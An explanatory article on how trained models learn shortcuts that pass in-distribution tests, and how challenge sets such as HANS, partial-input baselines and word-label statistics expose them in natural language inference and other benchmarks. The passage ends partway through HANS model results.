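# Out-of-distribution challenge datasets: finding and fixing shortcut reliance in trained models

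## How a model can pass a test without learning the task

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on data like a model's training data but fails in other cases where the intended rule still holds. Ordinary tests often cannot separate the two rules, so a model that relies on a shortcut may get the same high score as one that has learned the task. A challenge set is a test made of items that a suspected shortcut gets wrong. The best-known challenge set, HANS (2019), tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. Researchers use such sets to find shortcuts and to check whether a change in the training data has removed them.

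### Training and testing

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on examples with known answers, computes a penalty for the errors (the loss), and uses gradient descent to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For models that sort inputs into categories, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the correct label. Language models are normally trained twice, first on a large body of general text and then, in a stage called finetuning, on a smaller collection of examples for one task.

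A large model can memorise its training examples, so doing well on them is little evidence that it has learned the task. Developers therefore shuffle their data, train on most of it and hold back the rest as a test set. This is a good way to detect memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the held-out ones.

Shuffling also means that the training and test sets come from the same source by the same process. Researchers call such a test set in-distribution, or "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the condition as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label. Each combination of input and label is as likely in the training set as in the test set. When the equation does not hold,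 the test set is out-of-distribution. A test set of X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training images would be an example.

### Natural language inference

Much of the research on challenge sets concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and decides how the second relates to the first. If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, then "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the label is *entailment*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is *neutral*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment, so the label is *contradiction*.

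These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They hired about 2,500 online crowdworkers. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Basing both sentences in a pair on the same photograph helps settle what they refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat, and two captions for one photograph normally are about the same thing. For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label independently. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases, so wrong labels are a small part of the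 problem with this kind of data.

Captions are short and literal. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) instead used premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Their corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs, with hypotheses written by 387 workers. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

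### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

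Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. It could also have used shape or, since the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. People prefer shape, but nothing in the training pictures makes it a better choice than the other two. The choice of network also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same operations at every position in an image.

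"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules into nested groups. Of all possible rules, some fit the training data, some of those also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still keep working out of distribution. A rule that only memorises the training data fails the in-distribution test, while a shortcut passes it and fails only out of distribution.

A formal version comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Let $f^*$ be the intended rule, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of training inputs, and $|r|$ the length in bits of a rule $r$ in some fixed description language. Then $r$ is a shortcut if

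$$r(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}, \quad \text{and} \quad |r| < |f^*|.$$

Suppose the task is to accept strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training data are all binary strings of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 should be accepted. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits the data perfectly and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

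This definition is stricter than the one from 2020 because it requires agreement on every training input, while many shortcuts in real data are right only most of the time. But it also explains why a model learns the shortcut. Whenever a shortcut exists, a learner that prefers the shortest rule consistent with its data will learn it instead of the intended rule.

### Why a random split misses it

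A simplified NLI task has two answers, "entails" and "does not entail". One shortcut is to answer "entails" if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The sentences in this table are invented.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | The old farmer sold a horse. | The farmer sold a horse. | entails | entails |
| Collected | The farmer sold a horse. | The farmer bought a tractor. | does not | does not |
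| Collected | A nurse and a pilot ate lunch. | A pilot ate lunch. | entails | entails |
| Collected | A pilot ate lunch. | A pilot slept all day. | does not | does not |
| Collected | Two girls sang loudly in the park. | Two girls sang. | entails | entails |
| Collected | Two girls sang. | The girls own a piano. | does not | does not |
| Never collected | The pilot thanked the nurse. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | does not | entails |
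| Never collected | The shop closed early. | The store shut before its usual time. | entails | does not |

The shortcut gets every test item right no matter how the six collected pairs are split into training and test sets. The last two rows would expose it, but they are not among those six pairs, so no split can include them.

Real datasets contain some examples where the shortcut fails. If these make up 2% of the data, a random split puts them at about 2% of both the training and test sets, so a model that follows the shortcut scores about 98% on the test. A larger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

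The standard theory of learning has the same blind spot. Yang and colleagues start from a well-known bound: if a learner picks the shortest rule $r$ that fits $n$ random training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new data from the same distribution is at most

$$\frac{|r|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a 100-bit rule has a guaranteed error of at most 0.74%, and a 1,000-bit rule has a guaranteed error of at most about 7%. The shortcut is the shorter rule, so it gets the better guarantee. The guarantee is correct because the shortcut does work on data from the same source as the examples.

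In the same paper, Yang and colleagues trained two language models of the same design to evaluate nested expressions. One model received the full running record of the calculation, while the other received only the subproblem it was working on. On held-out calculations within the training length, both scored at least 99.6%. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the first model scored 24.5% and the second 99.3%. A model can fail on long inputs for reasons other than a shortcut, but the difference between these two did not show in their in-distribution scores.

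Test data from a different source will expose a shortcut only if they differ in a way that breaks it. The strongest of the three models that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The mismatched set is out-of-distribution in topic and style, but its hypotheses come from the same pool of workers, who followed much the same instructions. A shortcut that grew out of their writing habits would probably work there too.

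### Why models learn shortcuts

The training loss partly explains how a model can pass a test without learning the task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a simple rule is usually right, the loss does little to make a model learn a better one. If a model already follows a rule that is right on 98% of the training examples, only the other 2% still push it towards the intended rule, and it may be able to memorise those.

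How much a model relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as how reliably the feature indicates the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was a clue to the correct class. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied on the circle more than an ideal classifier would, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

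*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to give the label every time, but the networks used only the digit. Swapping the photograph for another did not change their answers, and larger networks behaved the same way.

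A model can rely on a shortcut even when it could predict every label without it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their training data, the intended feature always gave the right label, so a model could have brought the loss to zero with that feature alone. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger in scale, and the remaining 298 inputs were random noise. After gradient descent on 1,000 examples, a linear model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, on a test where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label.

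They attribute this to gradient descent on cross-entropy, which keeps making the model's answers more decisive even after every training answer is right. It tends towards the solution that does this with the smallest parameters, and a feature with large values needs only small parameters to have a large effect. The model can use that feature for most of the data and fit the exceptions by memorising their noise. The researchers chose the tenfold scale to imitate how networks pick up shortcuts early in training, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) have since proved for a small neural network that training picks up the simpler feature first, and that a strong enough shortcut then suppresses the intended one.

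More data of the same kind helps only sometimes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest total description of the data: a rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits for every example that it predicts imperfectly. Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 1,100, but the shortcut needs an extra tenth of a bit per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter total up to 10,000 examples, and the intended rule does beyond that. In their experiments with coloured handwritten digits, networks changed the features they used in the order this account predicts. But if the shortcut is right on every training example, as in the formal definition, it needs no extra bits, and the intended rule never gives the shorter total. On this account, very large datasets can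 also do harm, because with enough examples a network can shorten the total by learning complicated cues that hold only where the data came from.

### Making the two rules disagree

A challenge set consists of inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, so the model's answer is evidence of which one it follows. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", the correct answer is *entailment*. The word-overlap shortcut gives the same answer, so a correct response doesn't show which rule the model used. If the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", the shortcut still gives *entailment*, which is now wrong. Their dataset, HANS, contains thousands of sentence pairs that test this shortcut and two related ones. Each input in a challenge set must also have a correct answer.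 Geirhos and colleagues remark that white noise would be out-of-distribution for a model trained on photographs but would make a useless test, because nobody can say what the correct label is.

HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, is also the name of a horse. Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, and in the early 1900s the horse answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports how he found out what the horse was doing. Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of the answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain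 the difference. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. "Clever Hans effect" has since become one of the names for shortcut learning.

An earlier round of tests with smaller blinders nearly led to the wrong conclusion. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge of the blinders. He was right in 72% of those trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials where he certainly saw nobody. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made Hans seem to be right about half the time without seeing anyone, and so not to need the cue.

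## How a suspected shortcut is found

A challenge set starts from a suspicion about what a model is relying on, just as Pfungst fitted Clever Hans with blinders because he already suspected that the horse was getting its answers from the questioner. Some suspicions come from a model's mistakes, but many come from the dataset, where researchers look for features that predict the label but should not.

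### Leaving out part of the input

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so one of them alone should not give it away. A partial-input baseline checks whether it does. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep, for example the hypothesis.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
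3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

A model that always gave the most common label would score about 34% on SNLI, which serves as the baseline. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple classifier that looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypothesis and never sees the premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On MNLI, where the most common label gives about 35%, it scored 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones. The clue is in how the workers wrote, so the classifier does almost as well when the genre changes.

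Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, with the widest margin on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%). On the other four, it did no better than that baseline.

These gains come from different kinds of clues. In one dataset, a program made the false hypotheses by swapping in bad paraphrases, which often broke the grammar ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that their model correctly marked as not entailed and found that only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly marked as entailed. Another dataset has hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was sentient. The model could use knowledge about the world to predict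 that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" false, and using such knowledge is not obviously a shortcut.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so different models' data probably contains some of the same patterns.

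A low score from a model that sees only one part of the input doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because a shortcut can depend on both parts. Feng and colleagues built an example by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI. A premise marked A and a hypothesis marked B meant *entailment*, A with D meant *neutral*, and A with F meant *contradiction*. They arranged the other combinations so that every code word appeared equally often with every label. A model can therefore always predict the label from the pair of code words, but not from either one alone.

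Real data contain weaker clues of this kind. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 70.1% on SNLI. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which closes 15% of the gap to a perfect score. For example, the added noun "camera" led it to correctly label the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. The word wouldn't help a person, but in the most similar training examples, children were mostly smiling at a camera, which contradicts "crying".

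### Counting words and lengths

A partial-input baseline shows that a clue exists. To find out what it is, researchers count. For each word $w$ and label $l$, Poliak and colleagues computed

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33. In SNLI, "sleeping" scored 0.88 for *contradiction*, "Nobody" 1.00 for *contradiction*, and "tall" 0.93 for *neutral*.

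Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts and trace them to the workers' habits. Workers can easily contradict a caption about people doing something by writing that the people are asleep. "Cat" is associated with *contradiction*, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have started some of these habits. The example in the instructions for *entailment* described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to *entailment* in the finished corpus.

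Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers often wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail to the premise and an entailed one by deleting words from it. Deletion also leaves a high overlap with the premise, and the shortcuts that HANS tests are based on such overlap.

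A skewed share can be an accident if the word is rare. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore used a standard statistical test that also takes account of the number of occurrences $n$:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $p_0$ the share expected by chance, one third for SNLI. A word that occurs 30 times, 60% of them with one label, has a $z$ of about 3.1, while a word that occurs 30,000 times, 36% of them with one label, has a $z$ of about 9.8. After a correction for testing 28,000 words at once, the threshold is about 5, so only the common word counts as an artifact. The test picked out many words that a ranking by share would miss, including "for" and "to" as signs of *neutral*.

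Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data from the same people doesn't help. Suppose a word should appear equally often with two labels, but writers who draft an example pairing it with the less expected label discard the draft with probability $r$ and start again. The word then appears with the expected label in $1/(2-r)$ of the examples that contain it. If $r$ is one half, that is 67%, however large the dataset grows.

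Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually means that a film review is positive, but a competent reader would not decide on that word alone, since it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Calling the correlation spurious is a decision about what the task should be. They acknowledge that someone who only wanted to sort film reviews could reasonably use the word.

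### Whether the full model uses the clue

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone, but not that ordinary NLI models rely on this when given both sentences. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the hard items may also be harder for a model that reads both sentences properly.

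*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares the situation to that of a student whose exercises allow cheating. The student has to cheat if a teacher removes the information needed to do the exercises properly, but may still learn the right method from the full exercises.

One test of whether models ignore the premise used 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. Each premise was rewritten so that the correct label changed, but the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field was replaced with one about a girl on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would still answer *contradiction*, which is now wrong.

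RoBERTa, a full-input model, scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible label changes, so it clearly used the premise. On the sixth, from *neutral* to *entailment*, it scored 42%. Each change had only 50 examples. The average over all six was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, and the artifacts may explain part of that drop. Srikanth and Rudinger claim only that the model often overrides the artifacts, and they call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

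Whether models rely on a partial-input shortcut also depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which should turn almost any answer into *neutral*, and counted how many *entailment* and *contradiction* answers changed. Models finetuned on MNLI changed only 47% to 82% of these answers, while models changed at least 97% on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset. They also changed about 98% or more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, even though partial-input models do very well on it. A strong partial-input score was therefore a correct sign of shortcut reliance for MNLI but a misleading one for SQuAD 2.0.

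The random swap can miss other shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relies on word overlap would pass almost perfectly, because two unrelated sentences share few words.

### Training on the test set

Many recent benchmarks come with no training set, so researchers usually run a blind test, in which they give an already trained model the questions without the images or sound. On the Spanish speech benchmark *ESCUCHA* (2026), a language model given no audio scored 41.0%, compared with 23.1% for random guessing and 74.4% for the best audio model. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, takes a majority vote of three language models given the answer options without the question.

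A blind test measures what a model can already answer, but misses patterns it could learn from the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for those patterns in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a visual benchmark's questions into five parts, finetune a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth, all without the images. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it.

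| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they are an option, and a bookcase is the answer in none of its 42. MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o still got 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions right without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining, which needs a different remedy.

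They then wrote filters that removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, mainly the predictable ones. For a video model finetuned on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions were removed, not how many. The smaller set still has some shortcuts, and the method cannot find any that involve the image itself.

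### Cleaning surface cues out of a truthfulness test

Simple counts can still reveal shortcuts in widely used benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and its current version asks them to choose between a true and a false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features, such as its length and its number of negations and hedging words. A simple classifier given only these features, without the questions, told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Without the negation count, its accuracy was 62.5%.

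The cleaning procedure removes the pair of answers that most strengthens the pattern, refits the classifier, and repeats until the classifier is close to chance. It then puts back any pairs that do no harm. This reduced 790 pairs to 476 and the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The accuracy is low partly because the procedure selects pairs using the same six features. Other cues may remain.

A separate test gives better evidence that the cleaning removed something models use. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedges and greater length typical of true ones. They trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of nine models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on the full benchmark, 24.2% after training on random subsets of 476 pairs, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned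 set. Eight of the nine classifiers did better with the cleaned set than with the full one, though for some the difference was small.

Whether negation is a shortcut here is debatable, because the questions are about misconceptions and "No, that is a myth" is often the right kind of answer. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that wording should not reveal so much about which answers are correct in a general test of truthfulness. Length is a clearer shortcut in another benchmark, HaluEval QA, where made-up answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones average 2.3.

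### Transfer in both directions

If two datasets cover the same task but come from different sources, researchers can train a model on each and test it on the other. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) does this with two collections of Urdu news. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones average 35. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average about 160 to 170 words.

A model trained on Ax-to-Grind scored 92.9% on held-out articles from the same collection. On Notri-Fact, it labeled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although only about half of them were. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind was right 77.3% of the time. This asymmetry is consistent with the first model using length as a shortcut and labeling long articles fake, because every article in Notri-Fact is long by the standards of Ax-to-Grind.

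This does not prove that length was the cause. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, accuracy within that collection fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%, so the model may have had other good clues. But this check is also weak, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words, so some difference in length remained. The two collections also differ in topic and source. To isolate length, a researcher would need to compare articles that differ in length and little else.

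### Why the data cannot settle it

All these methods find features that predict the label. Deciding whether such a feature is a shortcut takes a further judgement, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the training data alone is not enough to make it. Their example has two features, which in their experiments are the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. There are two shapes, two colours and two labels, and each shape and each colour predicts one label.

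| Shape points to the correct label | Colour points to the correct label | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

One way to produce this table is to label each digit by its shape, with a random error 25% of the time, and then colour it to match that label in 80% of cases in one half of the data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. Shape is then the intended feature and colour is the shortcut.

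The same table results if shape is the shortcut: the label comes from the colour, with an error 15% of the time, and the shape matches the label in 80% of cases in one half and 70% in the other. The share in the top row is again $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$, and the other rows agree too. Collecting more examples would only make the estimates of these four shares more precise. The difference between 75% and 85% doesn't show which feature is the shortcut, since the better predictor can be either the intended feature or the shortcut.

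Lin and colleagues trained models on both versions and tested them on digits where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows which half each example came from | Accuracy when colour is the shortcut | Accuracy when shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
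| EIIL, which guesses the groups from a first model's behaviour | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for features that predict equally well in every group | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without the extra information failed on one of the two versions. EIIL appears to succeed when colour is the shortcut, but it assumes that the first model relied on the shortcut. IRM succeeded on both versions because the intended feature was equally reliable in the two halves and the shortcut was not.

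Knowing which group each example belongs to helps expose a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability differs between groups. The hypothesis-only clue in MNLI was about as strong in the mismatched genres as in the matched ones, so grouping the examples by genre would probably not expose it. A person can identify the clue as a shortcut from the task definition, which requires the label to depend on the premise, and can use the same definition to build a challenge set for it.

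## How HANS was built and what it showed

HANS is a challenge set of this kind. McCoy and colleagues built it around three rules that models trained on MNLI might be following.

### The three heuristics

All three rules predict "entailment" based on how the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. The *lexical overlap* heuristic, which is the word-overlap shortcut already described, predicts it whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order. The *subsequence* heuristic requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise. The *constituent* heuristic also requires that run to be a complete unit in the premise's parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases and clauses. Each rule gives the correct label for some pairs but not others.

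| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | not entailment |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | entailment |
| Subsequence | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. | not entailment |
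| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. | The judges shouted. | entailment |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | not entailment |

"Tourists helped the lawyer" is an unbroken run of words but not a constituent, because it takes only part of the phrase "angry tourists". "The actor slept" is a whole clause, so it is a constituent. If $L$, $S$ and $C$ are the sets of pairs to which the three heuristics apply, in the order above, then

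$$C \subset S \subset L.$$

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore also fail on every pair where the subsequence or constituent heuristic fails, while a model that follows only the constituent heuristic will fail only where the hypothesis is a constituent of the premise.

### Why these rules were plausible

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies. A pair supports the heuristic if its label is *entailment* and contradicts it otherwise. Each row of counts includes the rows below it.

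| Heuristic | Supporting | Contradicting | Heuristic is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

These pairs make up only about 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples, so a model that gets them wrong loses very little accuracy on the ordinary test. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that crowdworkers caused the imbalance by reusing the premise's words to save effort, a habit already seen in SNLI.

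Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly with a second crude rule that predicts "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation word. It can keep the overlap heuristic for everything else, which leaves 128 exceptions against 2,158 supporting cases.

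An earlier pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018), had found models doing this. It tested five neural networks on 88 pairs such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". None of the hypotheses followed from its premise. The networks scored between 3% and 24%, and most of their correct answers were on pairs with a negation word in the premise only. The negation didn't affect the correct answer, since hearing that the tapes matter doesn't entail hearing the tapes either. Without the negation words, the scores fell to between 0% and 3%.

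McCoy and Linzen also conjectured that untrained workers would almost never write a false hypothesis by cutting an incomplete piece out of the premise. The later MNLI counts support this. Only 14 contradicting examples have a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise but not a constituent, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

### From template to sentence pair

Because MNLI contains so few exceptions, McCoy and colleagues generated their own. For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, then produced 1,000 pairs from each template. Some templates have several versions, such as one that adds a phrase to the subject and another that adds it to the object. HANS has 30,000 pairs in total, and a model that gives the same answer to all of them scores 50%.

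One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic is

$$\text{The } N_1\ P\ \text{the } N_2\ V. \;\nrightarrow\; \text{The } N_2\ V.$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are nouns, $P$ is a preposition, $V$ is a verb, and the crossed arrow means "does not entail". Filling the slots with "managers", "near", "scientist" and "resigned" gives the premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis "The scientist resigned." In the premise, the managers resigned, so the correct answer is *not entailment*. But the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so the subsequence heuristic gives *entailment*. To get the pair right, a model must connect "resigned" to the more distant noun.

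Some word choices would let a model answer without comparing the premise and hypothesis. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis simply because it is absurd. McCoy and colleagues therefore used a core vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb, or a plausible object of every verb that takes one (both scientists and managers can resign, for example). They checked their additions to this vocabulary by hand. This prevents a model from succeeding through the kind of hypothesis-only clue that the partial-input baselines exploited in SNLI and MNLI.

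As a second control, for templates that depend on which sentence patterns a verb can appear in, the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant pattern. For example, to recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model must have learned that "believed" can introduce a whole clause. It would be unfair to test a model on this if its training data had only shown "believed" with a simple object.

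HANS also keeps its three parts separate. Hypotheses in the lexical overlap part are never subsequences of the premise, and those in the subsequence part are never constituents. Otherwise, a model following only the constituent heuristic could fail on some lexical overlap items and appear to ignore word order. But every constituent item is also a case of lexical overlap, so a failure there doesn't show which of the three heuristics is responsible.

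Finally, HANS has two labels where MNLI has three. If the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", then "The actor helped the judge" might still be true, which makes it *neutral*. But the premise suggests that the help went only one way, so an annotator could reasonably choose *contradiction*. To avoid marking models down over such disputes, McCoy and colleagues took each model's most probable label out of three and counted both *neutral* and *contradiction* as *non-entailment*. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference. If anything, counting both as *non-entailment* helps the models on the difficult half of HANS, because picking one of the three labels at random would give the correct answer there two times in three.

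### What the four models did

The researchers chose models that represent sentences in different ways. DA matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no information about their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree supplied with the sentence. Only BERT was pretrained on general text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: lexical | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
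|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

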